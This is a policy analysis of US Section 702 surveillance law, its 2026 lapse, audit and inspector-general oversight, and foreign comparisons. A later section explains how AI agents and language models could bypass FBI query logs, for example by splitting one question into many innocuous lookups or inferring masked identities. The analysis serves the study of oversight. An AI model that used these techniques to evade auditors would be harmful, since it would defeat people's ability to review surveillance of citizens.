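Congress gave Section 702 an expiry date, and has generally made its changes to the law when renewing it. In April 2026 the House voted 235 to 191 to extend it to 2029, without a warrant requirement. Democratic support collapsed after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official and political ally, to run the intelligence agencies temporarily. According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, the Senate voted 47 to 52 on 5 June against taking up the House's bill. The law expired on 12 June.

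Collection didn't stop when Section 702 lapsed, because existing court orders stay in force until they expire, and the court had approved a new one-year certification in March. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that companies must still comply and that the court still supervises the programme. The Brennan Center calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. That date appears in the most recent account, *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), published on 4 December by a community news site. Jay Clayton, now Director of National Intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, but warned that companies might stop cooperating.

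In November Clayton, the Attorney General and the CIA director asked Congress to restore the law. Supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. More than 25 civil society groups object that this would prevent a separate vote on warrants. Negotiators had not settled the question by 18 November. Senator Ron Wyden, the programme's best-known critic, said he had never felt so close to real reform (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*).

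If Congress does nothing by March, the government will generally need an individual order for each target. The court could hardly process 350,000 orders, and many targets would not qualify because they merely know something useful and don't work for a foreign power. Two senior Republican senators have already asked the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. The court would probably have no say over surveillance under such an order, so letting the law expire could leave foreigners, and the Americans who write to them, with less judicial protection than they have now.

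### Should agents need a warrant to search for Americans?

Reformers start from an inconsistency in the rules. The government needs an individual court order, based on probable cause, to target a salesman in Milwaukee. But if it already holds his emails because he wrote to a surveillance target in Dubai, an FBI agent can search for them without such an order.

A federal trial court in New York accepted this argument in the case of Agron Hasbajrami, a permanent resident. Agents arrested him in 2011 as he tried to board a flight on his way to Pakistan. He pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists, and learned only after his sentencing that some of the evidence derived from Section 702. In a ruling published in early 2025, the judge held that collecting his emails had been lawful but that searching them by his name was a separate search, which presumptively needed a warrant. She relied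 partly on an appeals court's comparison with mobile phones, which police can lawfully seize during an arrest but still need a warrant to look through.

The New York ruling helped Hasbajrami little. The judge still admitted the evidence under the good-faith exception, because agents in 2011 could not have known they needed a warrant. His second appeal is pending. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) notes that the ruling was the first of its kind. The surveillance court took the opposite view in 2024.

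Officials make two main arguments against a warrant. The weaker one, made by Kash Patel, the FBI director, is that agents protecting the public need to search the data in real time. But the queries about Hasbajrami spanned many months, and the judge found it "simply inconceivable" that getting a warrant would have frustrated the investigation. The reformers' bills also make an exception for emergencies.

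Their better argument is that agents often run a query before they have any evidence. The FBI may have a name from a tip and want to know whether it matters, or it may be trying to warn a hospital that foreign hackers are probing its network. It cannot show probable cause against someone it knows little about, or against a victim. An emergency exception does not solve this if the government must still show probable cause to a judge within days, as it must under FISA's existing emergency procedure. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), a staff report that the board did not vote on, found that such queries had helped to avert threats to life and infrastructure. It also raised the concern that paperwork and fear of punishment might already be deterring agents from running useful queries.

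The FBI's figures suggest that this argument covers only some queries. Of the 7,413 search terms about Americans that it used in the year to November 2025, at least 3,934 concerned people who were already targets or subjects of an FBI investigation. Agents should often be able to show probable cause against them, or explain to a judge why they can't. Another 786 were used mainly to protect the person concerned, whom agents could often ask for consent. The rest are harder to classify.

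The court's workload would also be smaller than the number of search terms suggests. Sending every term to the surveillance court would give it nearly thirty times as many applications as it received in 2025, but one person can account for ten terms, and many queries find nothing. The SAFE Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Mike Lee proposed in 2024, would let agents run queries freely and make them go to a judge only to read an American's messages, with exceptions for emergencies, consent and some cybersecurity searches. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law (2026) published a critic's complaint that the 2026 version repackages a bill that Congress has already rejected. However, a similar House amendment failed in April 2024 on a tied vote of 212 to 212.

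Under the SAFE Act, an FBI agent could find out that an American salesman had been emailing a broker in Dubai, but couldn't read the emails without probable cause. Officials think this is when an agent most needs to read them. Reformers reply that the FBI should not be able to read an American's private emails just because the NSA is monitoring one of his customers. The reformers have the stronger case where the FBI is already investigating the American, and a law could start by requiring probable cause in those cases.

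### Britain's double lock

Britain already requires something like the warrant that American reformers want. Under the "double lock" in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister must sign the most intrusive surveillance warrants and a judicial commissioner (a serving or retired senior judge) must approve them before they take effect. In an urgent case the warrant can take effect first, but a commissioner must review it within three working days and can cancel it.

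The agencies can obtain a warrant to intercept international communications in bulk. As under Section 702, the judge approves the programme but doesn't choose the targets. But to search the results for the messages of someone known to be in Britain, the agency generally needs a second warrant for that person, also signed by a minister and approved by a judge.

Commissioners also consider whether a warrant is necessary and proportionate, meaning that the benefit justifies the intrusion. The surveillance court in Washington weighs privacy too, under the Fourth Amendment, but that amendment gives little or no protection to foreigners abroad. A British judge can consider the broker's privacy as well as the salesman's. The commissioners' office also has its own inspectors, who visit the agencies and examine their records, while the American court has to rely on the Justice Department to do this.

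The British system also has weaknesses. Commissioners review the minister's reasoning instead of deciding afresh, and they rarely refuse a warrant. They don't publish their warrant decisions, so outsiders know less about their objections than about those of Bates or Boasberg. They can also be misled. MI5, the domestic security service, kept intercepted data for years without proper controls on copying and deletion. The commissioners learned of this only in 2019, after approving warrants on the assumption that the safeguards worked.

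### What the European Court of Human Rights requires

The double lock replaced a scheme in which ministers approved bulk interception without a judge. The campaign group Big Brother Watch and other organisations challenged the older scheme after Edward Snowden's leaks. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that bulk interception can be lawful, but only with "end-to-end safeguards". Because intrusion grows as an agency moves from intercepting traffic to applying search terms, reading messages and keeping or sharing them, the state must assess necessity and proportionality at each stage. A body independent of the government must authorise the operation at the start, and there must be independent supervision and review afterwards.

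Britain's old scheme failed on three points. No independent body authorised the interception, a failing the double lock later addressed. Warrant applications did not describe the categories of search terms, and analysts could use terms linked to a particular person without prior internal approval.

The European standard would add two safeguards that Section 702 lacks. American rules require a lawyer's or supervisor's approval for many queries about Americans, but an agent can generally search for a foreigner's name without approval. The European standard protects any identifiable person, whatever their nationality, so someone would have to approve a search for a French journalist whose emails had been collected. The authorising body would also receive a description of the kinds of search terms before collection began, whereas the American court sees general targeting rules.

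This approval can come from inside the agency, however, so the European standard requires less than the SAFE Act does for Americans. Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque wrote in a separate opinion that the ruling had opened the gates to an electronic Big Brother in Europe. The European standard also allows agencies to intercept traffic in bulk and filter it later, whereas Section 702 requires them to choose each target before collecting anything.

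## What do audit logs and inspectors general catch?

The surveillance court learns of most violations from Justice Department lawyers who read the FBI's audit logs. These lawyers are good at finding mistakes that many agents make or that one agent repeats. They are much less likely to notice an agent who looks up one person for a bad reason and writes down a good one. By going back to the case files, inspectors general have found serious errors that routine audits missed. But their reviews can take well over a year, and President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025.

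### Following one query through an audit

An FBI agent who wants to search the Section 702 data for the pump salesman in Milwaukee has to choose to include that data and mark the search as concerning an American. The log then records the search term, the agent's identity and written reason, the name of the FBI lawyer who approved the search and the approval date.

Each week the FBI sends its logs to the Justice Department's National Security Division, whose lawyers also represent the intelligence agencies before the court. The lawyers check every query marked as concerning an American. The FBI's Office of Internal Auditing checks the same queries in parallel. If an entry is unclear, the auditors usually email the agent.

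The agent needs specific grounds for expecting a query to return foreign intelligence, and a search term narrow enough not to return much else. A query that fails either requirement is improper, and so is one for which the agent skipped a required step. Even a spelling mistake makes a query improper, because an agent who gets one letter of a person's address wrong has searched for someone else, about whom he has no facts.

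The division reports every violation to the court, and the department includes them in its twice-yearly reports to Congress. The FBI separately decides whether the agent was negligent. After a first finding of negligence, the agent loses access to the data until he retrains. After a second within two years, a lawyer must approve all his queries for between two weeks and a year. A third can end his access permanently. Suspected deliberate misconduct goes to the Inspection Division, which handles discipline.

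*A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), by the Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General, reports that the lawyers checked 9,089 queries about Americans in the year after Congress tightened the rules in April 2024 and found 127 improper. Of those, 68 failed the legal test for a query. Agents had mistyped 37 of the 68 and left out an agreed limit, such as a type of case, in another 13. In the other 18, about one in 500 of all the queries checked, the agent lacked enough facts to justify the search. Most of the remaining violations were missing approvals.

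Few agents received a penalty. Between June 2023 and November 2024 the FBI decided more than 800 cases and found negligence in six. It referred one employee for possible deliberate misconduct in searching for members of media organisations. The government's fact sheet *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026) states that anyone involved in an improper query immediately loses access pending review. But the inspector general had found that suspension of access was not automatic, and that officials sometimes waived it for errors such as typos.

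The full check covers only queries that agents have marked as concerning Americans. The lawyers sample the rest, visiting the largest field offices every other year and the others every three or four years. In samples of about 11,000 queries that agents had marked as not concerning Americans, they found 66 that did. One employee, working from outdated guidance, had run 37 of those.

### Why the numbers fell

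FBI staff ran more than 278,000 improper searches between 2020 and early 2022, according to the encyclopedia article *FBI Section 702 query violations*. They searched for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, suspects in the attack on the Capitol, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. The analyst who ran the donor search believed that foreigners were trying to influence the campaign. The Justice Department found that only eight of the search terms had enough of a foreign connection.

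Software design caused much of the trouble. The FBI's systems searched Section 702 data automatically unless the user opted out, because the designers did not want agents to miss a threat. As a result, many agents searched it without knowing. A batch tool also let them search thousands of names under one justification, so a single bad decision could produce thousands of violations.

In the summer of 2021, the FBI reversed the default so that agents had to opt in. ODNI publishes official counts each year, including for the period after the change.

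| Year to November | FBI queries about Americans | What changed during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Agents must opt in; large batches need a lawyer's approval |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Searches for politicians and journalists need the deputy director's approval |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Agents must write their reason before searching; all batches need a lawyer's approval |
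| 2024 | 5,518 | Every query about an American needs approval |
| 2025 | 7,413 | |

One investigation into foreign hackers accounts for most of the jump in 2021, which makes the later fall look steeper than it was. The number in 2022 was still 86 per cent lower than in 2020. The surveillance court called the opt-in rule the "only apparent explanation" for the sudden decline that followed.

The share of reviewed queries that failed the test also fell, from 9.4 per cent in 2021 to 3.1 per cent in 2022 and then below 1 per cent. The inspector general partly credits the requirement to give a written reason. At first agents could pick a reason from a menu, and the court doubted that this made them think. The FBI then required them to type it before reading the results. Some found ways around this, and since September 2023 the system has not run a search until they have typed the reason. The NSA's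 inspector general found that the agency had not finished its own system for preventing improper searches, according to POGO, a watchdog group.

Audits prompted most of these changes, but the changes did more than audits alone could have. An opt-in box prevents a bad search, whereas lawyers find one only after someone has already read the messages.

The evidence that the stricter rules also deter useful searches is thin. Some officials told the inspector general that they had heard colleagues talk of "FISA jail", but nobody who ran searches admitted to being reluctant, and neither the FBI nor the Justice Department had studied why the number of searches kept falling.

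### Searches that the log did not record

The compliance figures leave out any search that the system failed to log. Lawyers in the National Security Division have no direct access to the FBI's main database, but they sometimes watch staff use it. That is how they discovered in August 2024 that the FBI had a filtering tool whose use was not recorded. It let users choose a person from a list of people in contact with a target and read that person's messages. The lawyers concluded that each use was a query, so the system should have asked for a reason and an approval.

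The FBI has since changed the filter so that it logs each use, and turned it back on. The division thought most of the unlogged searches would have passed the test, because each one narrowed a search the agent had already run. That is plausible, but nobody can check it. In testimony to Congress, Goitein (2026) called the gap an "enormous caveat" to the FBI's improved record. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), citing press accounts of the court's secret March ruling, adds that the FBI kept using a similar tool, apparently with the Justice Department's approval. If so, the 2025 count is too low as well.

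### The arithmetic of sampling

Before 2024 the lawyers read only a fraction of the FBI's queries about Americans, and in 2023 the court acknowledged that they might have missed serious violations. The chance of missing violations depends on how common they are. If a share p of all queries is improper and auditors pick n queries at random, each pick has a 1 − p chance of being proper. The chance that all n are proper is then (1 − p)^n, and the chance of finding at least one improper query is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

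If 1 per cent of queries are improper, a sample of 100 has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one. At the 2021 failure rate of 9.4 per cent, the same sample would almost certainly include several. If the donor search accounted for 19,000 of three million queries, a sample of 1,000 would have a better than 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

Suppose an agent runs five searches on a former girlfriend in a year when the FBI runs a million. A random sample of 1,000 searches has about a 0.5 per cent chance of including any of the five. Auditors would need to read about 450,000 entries to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

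An auditor who finds the entry may still miss the abuse, because the agent will have typed in a false reason. Suppose an auditor recognizes the reason as false one time in four. Reading all million entries would then catch him about 76 per cent of the time, but the sample of 1,000 would catch him about once in 800 years. Random audits are therefore good at finding habits, such as a misunderstood rule or a careless office, but poor at finding rare, deliberate abuse. The FBI's rotating visits to field offices are even less likely to catch an agent whose office isn't due for a visit that year.

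There are now only a few thousand queries a year, so the lawyers can read them all. This removes the sampling problem, but agents can still give false reasons for their searches. In a larger system, auditors would need to target suspicious entries, such as repeated searches for a name that appears in none of an agent's cases, or searches for the agent's relatives and neighbours.

The FBI already treats searches for politicians, journalists and religious groups, among others, as sensitive. Agents marked 1,075 of the 9,089 queries this way, and the lawyers found that all of them passed the test, though agents had not obtained the proper approval for a few others. Paul Abbate, the deputy director until January 2025, told the inspector general that he had refused several requests. The inspector general could not examine these refusals because the FBI does not record them. The FBI rejected a recommendation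 from the inspector general's office to start doing so, arguing that it would take extra resources and wouldn't protect anyone's privacy. The office replied that a spreadsheet would be enough. A list of refusals would help an auditor see whether someone had repeatedly asked to search for the same person, such as a senator.

### What inspectors general found in the files

In 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general reported on national security letters, which the FBI uses to demand telephone, bank and credit records without a judge's approval. The FBI made about 143,000 requests by such letters from 2003 to 2005 and identified 26 possible violations itself. The inspector general's staff read 293 letters in 77 case files at four field offices and found 22 possible violations that the FBI had not reported. Four offices may not be typical, but the FBI had clearly missed many violations.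 It had also sent telephone companies at least 739 "exigent letters", which asked for records at once because of an emergency, though in some cases there was no emergency.

The inspector general's 2019 review of four applications to surveil Carter Page examined more than a million records and interviewed over 100 witnesses. It found 17 significant errors and omissions. For example, the FBI had not told the court that Page had been an approved contact of another US agency, which would have made some of his dealings with Russians look less suspicious. When a colleague later asked about this, an FBI lawyer altered an email to say that Page had not been a source. He pleaded guilty to making a false statement. The inspector general found no documents or testimony showing that political bias had led the FBI to open the investigation.

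To find out whether the Page case was unusual, the inspector general compared 29 applications from eight field offices with their supporting files. FBI rules known as the Woods Procedures require agents to keep a document backing up every fact they give the court. The FBI could not find the files for four of the applications, and the other 25 all contained apparent errors or unsupported statements, about 20 each on average. Axios' *DOJ watchdog finds flaws in FISA process beyond Carter Page application* (2020) described this as errors in all 29.

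The follow-up report in September 2021 counted over 400 breaches of the Woods Procedures in the 29 applications, and found that the FBI's files were missing or incomplete for roughly 180 of some 7,000 others. But the government had by then reported 209 errors in the 29 applications to the court and considered only four of them material. Most of the errors were sloppy record-keeping, and little in the 29 applications resembled what had happened to Page.

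The judges who approved these applications had not seen the errors because they read only the applications, while the supporting files stayed with the FBI. The Justice Department checked some files, but it told field offices in advance which ones, so agents had time to find missing documents. Even so, its reviewers had found about 390 problems in 39 of 42 applications. FBI headquarters had not used these results to look for a pattern.

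A Woods check also can't show what the agent left out of the application, because it tests only whether a document supports each statement. Investigators found the omissions about Page by reading far beyond the file. That took them more than a year and a half, so an inspector general can do it for only a few cases.

### How much depends on independence

People report few of their own mistakes. In the year government lawyers found 127 improper queries about Americans, FBI field offices reported four on their own initiative. The Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2026), which audits agencies for Congress, found the same weakness in FBI "assessments", inquiries that agents can open without evidence of a crime. The FBI relies on staff to report their own breaches in assessments, and acknowledged that this probably produces an undercount.

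The National Security Division is independent of the FBI but is still part of the government. An inspector general's report, summarised by the privacy group EPIC (2022), said the two had disagreed about what the query test meant, and that poor communication had caused substantial delays in telling the court about violations. The division has nonetheless found most of the known violations, including the unlogged filter. But it depends on the FBI for its logs, and it also has to persuade the court to renew the programme.

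An inspector general has no such stake, but the 2025 review relied on the division's legal judgements and did not examine individual queries. Its 98.6 per cent compliance rate is therefore the Justice Department's assessment of the FBI. DOJ Office of the Inspector General staff acknowledged this and that they had only one year of data. Dan Bongino, by then the FBI's deputy director, declined to be interviewed, and the staff decided not to try to compel him because he had held the job for only a month of the period.

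The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes from outside the agencies that run them. In 2023 it recommended, by three votes to two, that a court approve searches for Americans. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the three members who had voted for this, all Democrats. That left one member, too few for the board to adopt a report or open a new investigation. Two of the three sued. The government argued that the law creating the board did not limit the president's power to remove its members. A trial judge disagreed in May 2025, but an appeals court put his ruling on hold. The board's 2026 report on Section 702 therefore came from its staff.

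The White House cited "changing priorities" when it dismissed the inspectors general that same month. Federal law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but refused to reinstate the eight who had sued, because the president could give proper notice and dismiss them again.

The Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, was not dismissed, but he left for another agency that summer. His office published its Section 702 review in October under an acting head, and the review criticised the FBI in several places. So there is no sign yet that the dismissals softened this office's work. But an acting inspector general who wants the permanent job needs the president's nomination, and after the dismissals he knows how easily he could lose that job.

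The FBI's Office of Internal Auditing was already weak. Attorney General William Barr ordered its creation in 2020, after the Page review, and specified that an assistant director should lead it. In early 2025 its national security unit had three employees and three contractors, with more than a dozen posts vacant. A government-wide hiring freeze then stopped it from filling them. In March 2025 the FBI told staff it would abolish the assistant director's post and move the office into the Inspection Division. The head of the office resigned in April. Staff told the inspector general that their duties hadn't changed, and he found it too early to judge the effect.

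The government can make a reasonable case for some of this. Presidents, unlike members of oversight boards, are elected, and even the inspector general thought it wasteful for two offices to check the same queries. The audits also continued. The 2024 law required the Justice Department to check every FBI query about an American only until April 2026, but the inspector general urged the department to keep doing so afterwards, and the FBI agreed.

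Critics reply that outsiders can no longer test what the government reports. Homeland Security News Wire's *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday* (2026) described the programme's oversight bodies as "deliberately disabled". That is a fair description of the board but an overstatement for the Justice Department's lawyers and inspector general, who are still at work. Public records are also slow to appear. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sued for the FBI's records of improper queries from June 2023 to August 2024. The FBI identified about 39,650 pages that might be relevant and planned to release 128 of them in the first month, according to *FISA Section 702 Noncompliance Records* (Eddington, 2026). At that rate, it would finish in about 26 years.

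Congress could repair much of this when it decides whether to restore Section 702, since it ordered both the full audits and the inspector general's review in 2024. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Jim Himes, who is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, supports the programme and wants to renew it before the newly elected Congress takes over. He expects the new Congress would pass "a very different 702". If he succeeds in renewing it early, Congress will have given up its best opportunity to demand stronger oversight.

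## What changes when a government uses AI to do the watching?

The FBI's query rules assume that an agent types in a name, reads the results and can get through only so much in a day. Software that can interpret language doesn't need a name and can run continuously. An agency that uses it can learn a great deal about Americans without creating the log entries that auditors look for. The US Supreme Court has not decided whether reading by software alone counts as a search. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass monitoring of Americans, and the government responded by shutting the company out of defence contracts.

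### Reading without readers

ICE plans to have nearly thirty contractors watch social media around the clock, and it has bought access to an AI platform that can analyse more than eight billion posts a day, according to Mackler (2026), in *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance*. Thirty people each reading one post a second for eight hours would get through about one in 9,000 of those posts, so the contractors will see little beyond what the software selects.

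The same thing can happen with private messages. Suppose an FBI analyst can search ten million messages collected under Section 702 and wants to know who is helping foreign buyers get around the export rules on centrifuge parts. A person reading one message a minute would need more than eighty years of full-time work to get through them. A language model, software trained on huge amounts of text to interpret ordinary writing, could read them all overnight with enough computers. The system divides the messages into 10,000 batches, asks the same question about each, and returns forty names, including that of the pump salesman in Milwaukee.

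A reviewer of the log would see 10,000 identical entries, or a single entry if the system records only what the analyst typed. Because nobody entered an American's name, the system would probably not mark the search as concerning an American. The Justice Department's lawyers would then see it only if it turned up in a sample. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* gives the example of a model that, when asked who is organising a protest, can pick out someone whose messages never contain the word "protest".

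Automated reading also weakens the rule that agencies delete most unreviewed information about Americans after five years. A senior official can keep material for longer by determining in writing that it serves a foreign intelligence purpose. Few messages used to reach that official, because an employee first had to read them and make the case for keeping them. A model can write these justifications in any quantity, according to Just Security. An official who spent one minute on each would need more than four working weeks to approve 10,000, so he would probably sign them in batches.

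### One question, many queries

An AI agent is software that carries out a task in several steps and chooses the steps itself. It can turn one instruction into dozens of queries, none of which looks intrusive.

Suppose a security office wants to know which of its agency's 4,000 employees is talking to a certain reporter. Searching Section 702 data for the reporter's name would require the approval of the FBI's deputy director. The office's AI agent instead finds five articles that contained leaked material and looks up, for each one, which employees had opened the relevant files that week. If one employee in five had done so each time, and the groups overlapped only by chance, the first lookup would leave 800 people, the second 160, the third 32, the fourth about six, and the fifth one or two.

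A reviewer would see five lookups of file-access records, each with a reason such as "security review" and no mention of the reporter, so all five would pass. This could happen without anyone meaning to evade the rule, since the analyst typed one sentence and the software used the quickest method. That makes it hard to apply the FBI's penalties for negligence and misconduct.

A better log would record the analyst's original instruction, tie every later query to it and store the answer, so that a reviewer could judge the whole task. Such a log might improve on the present system, because a human analyst who combines five results in his head leaves no record of it. But an agency has to build its tools that way, and the FBI's unlogged filter shows that this doesn't always happen. In July 2024 EPIC (2024) urged the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to find out whether intelligence agencies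 keep audit logs for AI at all, and how often supervisors read them. The following January the board lost the members it needed to open an investigation.

### What lawful data can reveal

When an intelligence report refers to an American only as "a U.S. person", an analyst who wants the name has to request it and show a need to know, and the agency records the request. Suppose three reports mention a U.S. person who sells industrial pumps, works near Lake Michigan and went to a trade fair in Hanover in April. The analyst asks a model to summarise them and suggest who the person is. The model runs thirty searches of exhibitor lists, company websites and business directories, and returns the salesman's name.

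A reviewer would see that an authorised analyst had opened three reports and that the software had then searched some public websites, but would have no unmasking request to examine. The name the software found could still affect what happens next, such as which databases the analyst searches or which lead he passes to the FBI.

It is unclear whether a warrant rule can cover a conclusion drawn from facts that the rule doesn't cover. In *Carpenter* the Supreme Court repeated an earlier remark that a search is still a search when the government has to draw inferences from what it collects, but the records in that case were themselves protected. Prosecutors can reply that detectives have always drawn conclusions from lawful evidence, and that doing so is not a search. That argument was more reassuring before AI, when reaching a conclusion took a detective a week and he would do that work only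 for someone he had reason to suspect.

The conclusions may also be wrong. Language models sometimes make things up, and Just Security explains why testing doesn't fully solve this for predictions about people. If a model marks a man as a likely attacker and he never attacks anyone, the model may have been wrong, or something may have stopped him. Intelligence standards require analysts to cite sources that a reader can check, but nobody can reliably trace a model's statement to the text that produced it, and a model may give different answers to the same question. Systems that make a model work from a fixed set of documents and cite them may help, but the government has not disclosed whether it uses any.

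### Buying instead of asking

The Stored Communications Act restricts what phone and email companies may give the government. It doesn't cover many apps that record people's locations, or stop data brokers (companies that buy and resell personal information) from selling to the government. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Congress Can Ensure AI Doesn’t Turbocharge Mass Surveillance* reports that in 2020 the US military paid for a tool that included location data from Muslim prayer apps and dating apps.

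Suppose an analyst wants to know who attended a church-hall meeting opposing a new detention centre. After *Chatrie*, police who demanded that information from Google would be conducting a search. The analyst's software instead checks a location feed that the agency has bought and finds 140 phones in the hall that evening. It runs 140 more queries to find where each phone spends the night and another 140 to look up those locations in a purchased address file, then returns a list of names.

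A reviewer would see 281 lookups in a commercial database the agency has paid to use. The reviewer would have no judge's order to compare them with, and the FBI's rules on Section 702 queries would not apply. The agency might not even log the lookups.

The Defense Intelligence Agency does not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant to buy or use commercial data for intelligence. The best argument for its view is that anyone can buy this data, including a foreign government, so it would be odd to bar only the country's own defense agencies from buying it. But someone who lets a prayer app use their location hardly expects the military to get that data. If an agency can buy a record that it would need a warrant to demand, the warrant requirement protects very little. *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* both concerned data that the government had compelled a company to provide, so neither settles the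 question.

The agencies have not policed their own data purchases well either. EPIC obtained a report in which ODNI found that there were no overall rules for these purchases, that agencies disagreed about what *Carpenter* meant, and that ODNI itself did not know how much data they were buying. The bipartisan Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026 would ban agencies from buying sensitive records without legal process and require a warrant to search Section 702 data using an American's name or other identifier. The Brennan Center supports the bill, but the Just Security article argues that Congress must also make agencies show that their deletion, masking and query rules still work when a language model does the reading.

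### When does a scan become a search?

If software reads ten million messages and flags 500, and an analyst opens 50 of those, the government could be said to have searched ten million messages, 500 or 50, and there is a serious argument for each number.

The argument that scanning by software alone isn't a search rests on the idea that privacy depends on what other people know. Software already reads nearly every email to filter out spam, and hardly anyone feels spied on. Orin Kerr, a law professor, argued in 2005 that a search of digital data happens when a person is able to observe it. His rule would also encourage agencies to let software discard innocent messages unread. But it made more sense when a computer could only sort messages and pass them to someone. A modern system could put a traveller on a list for questioning before anyone had read his messages.

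If only the 500 flagged messages count as searched, the search happens when the government first learns something about a particular person. The Supreme Court's drug cases lend this some support. In *United States v. Place* (1983), the Court concluded that a trained dog's sniff of luggage is not a search, because it reveals only whether the bag contains drugs. The unflagged messages are like the bags that the dog ignores. But a flag on a message usually reveals more than a sniff does, since people can lawfully write angry jokes, political rants and violent fiction. By the logic of *Place*, flagging such writing would be a search.

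The argument for counting everyone whose data the software scans as searched, and not only the people it flags, is that officers are responsible for what their tools do. If police opened every letter in a sorting office and kept only the suspicious ones, nobody would say that they had searched only those. In *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), which concerned the NSA's bulk collection of phone records, a federal appeals court noted that the agency's computers searched everybody's records each time they looked for a match. The court that condemned geofence warrants made a similar point about Google having to look through every user's account. The objection that a computer understands nothing was fair when computers only matched keywords, but it is harder to make about software that can summarise the state of someone's marriage. Yet if reading by software always counts as a search, almost any query of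 a large database searches everyone in it, and no judge could find probable cause for that.

The best time to require a judge's approval seems to be when the software flags someone, because by then there is a particular person and a stated ground for suspicion. The judge could also ask how often the software is wrong. The bulk reading before that point would still have no check. The European Court of Human Rights' stage-by-stage standard would add one, and judges would not have to decide which stage is the "real" search.

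### How well agencies check their own AI

In December 2024 the Justice Department's inspector general published an audit of AI at the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The FBI had set up an AI Ethics Council to review each proposed use, but reviews still pending that year had been waiting an average of 170 days, according to Biometric Update's *FBI, DEA deployment of AI raises privacy, civil rights concerns*. FBI staff also told the auditors that suppliers often build AI into ordinary software without disclosing it, so employees could be using AI that the council had never considered. The DEA had one AI tool, which came from outside the agency.

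Federal use of AI has since spread. Agencies reported 3,611 uses in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact". The Trump administration has also rescinded the Biden administration's framework for AI in national security.

The inventories depend on agencies listing their own systems. Records that campaigners obtained through a lawsuit show that ICE was running about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory of its parent, the Department of Homeland Security, listed 23. The department decides which tools are too sensitive to disclose. Customs and Border Protection, another of its agencies, has done better, with about 62 active systems in the same records and roughly 60 now listed publicly.

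Mackler also reports that the department's inspector general found the department had not done enough to show that its AI complies with its own rules on testing, privacy and civil rights. Before anyone had approved the required privacy assessment, one of its agencies expanded a tool that flags suspicious asylum applications to nationwide use. ICE formerly used an algorithm called Hurricane Score to estimate whether people awaiting immigration decisions would abscond. Closer monitoring by ICE raised a person's score, which could then justify monitoring them even more closely.

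In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) proposes giving agencies a stronger reason to test their AI systems. If a system had passed a defined audit, judges would presume that the technical part of the agency's decision was reasonable. The agency would have to document the system's purpose, data and error rates, deliberately try to make it fail, monitor it in use and record every change. An outside body would have to confirm that it had met the standard. An agency that did none of this would face a more sceptical judge. People could still challenge a decision by pointing to a specific flaw, such as a bias the audit missed.

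Judges could check that the audit documents exist, but not that they are accurate. Caputo acknowledges this and relies on several layers of auditors: units inside each agency, then inspectors general and the GAO, and a central reviewer for the riskiest systems. The agencies' own units may miss the same problems their colleagues miss, and since the dismissals of January 2025 inspectors general have had less job security than his scheme needs. He also warns that suppliers may refuse to reveal how their products work, and that officials may approve whatever the software recommends, which he would try to detect by looking for officials who never overrule it.

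Caputo wrote mainly about regulations and decisions on benefits, and his proposal would have further problems if applied to surveillance. Someone who loses a disability payment knows it and can sue, but people an agency watches in secret usually can't look for flaws that the audit missed. An audit of accuracy also doesn't test whether the agency had grounds to search for a particular person, so the software that named everyone in the church hall might pass.

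### Can the supplier set limits?

Agencies buy much of their AI from private companies, and a company can refuse to sell it for certain purposes. The Department of Defense began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department told the company to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The company also feared that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

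The disagreement seems to have been partly about purchased data. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the *New York Times* reported that the Pentagon's chief technology officer wanted to analyse bulk commercial data on Americans, including their locations and web browsing.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk" or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning the department's negotiator emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

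OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break, accepting a term that allowed all lawful purposes. After public criticism, it added a clause saying the department will not intentionally use its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal was "safety theater". The effect of either company's clause depends largely on how the department interprets it. The government doesn't regard Section 702 as mass domestic surveillance because it aims the programme at foreigners. Its analysts could therefore run a model over the salesman's emails and claim to have kept the promise.

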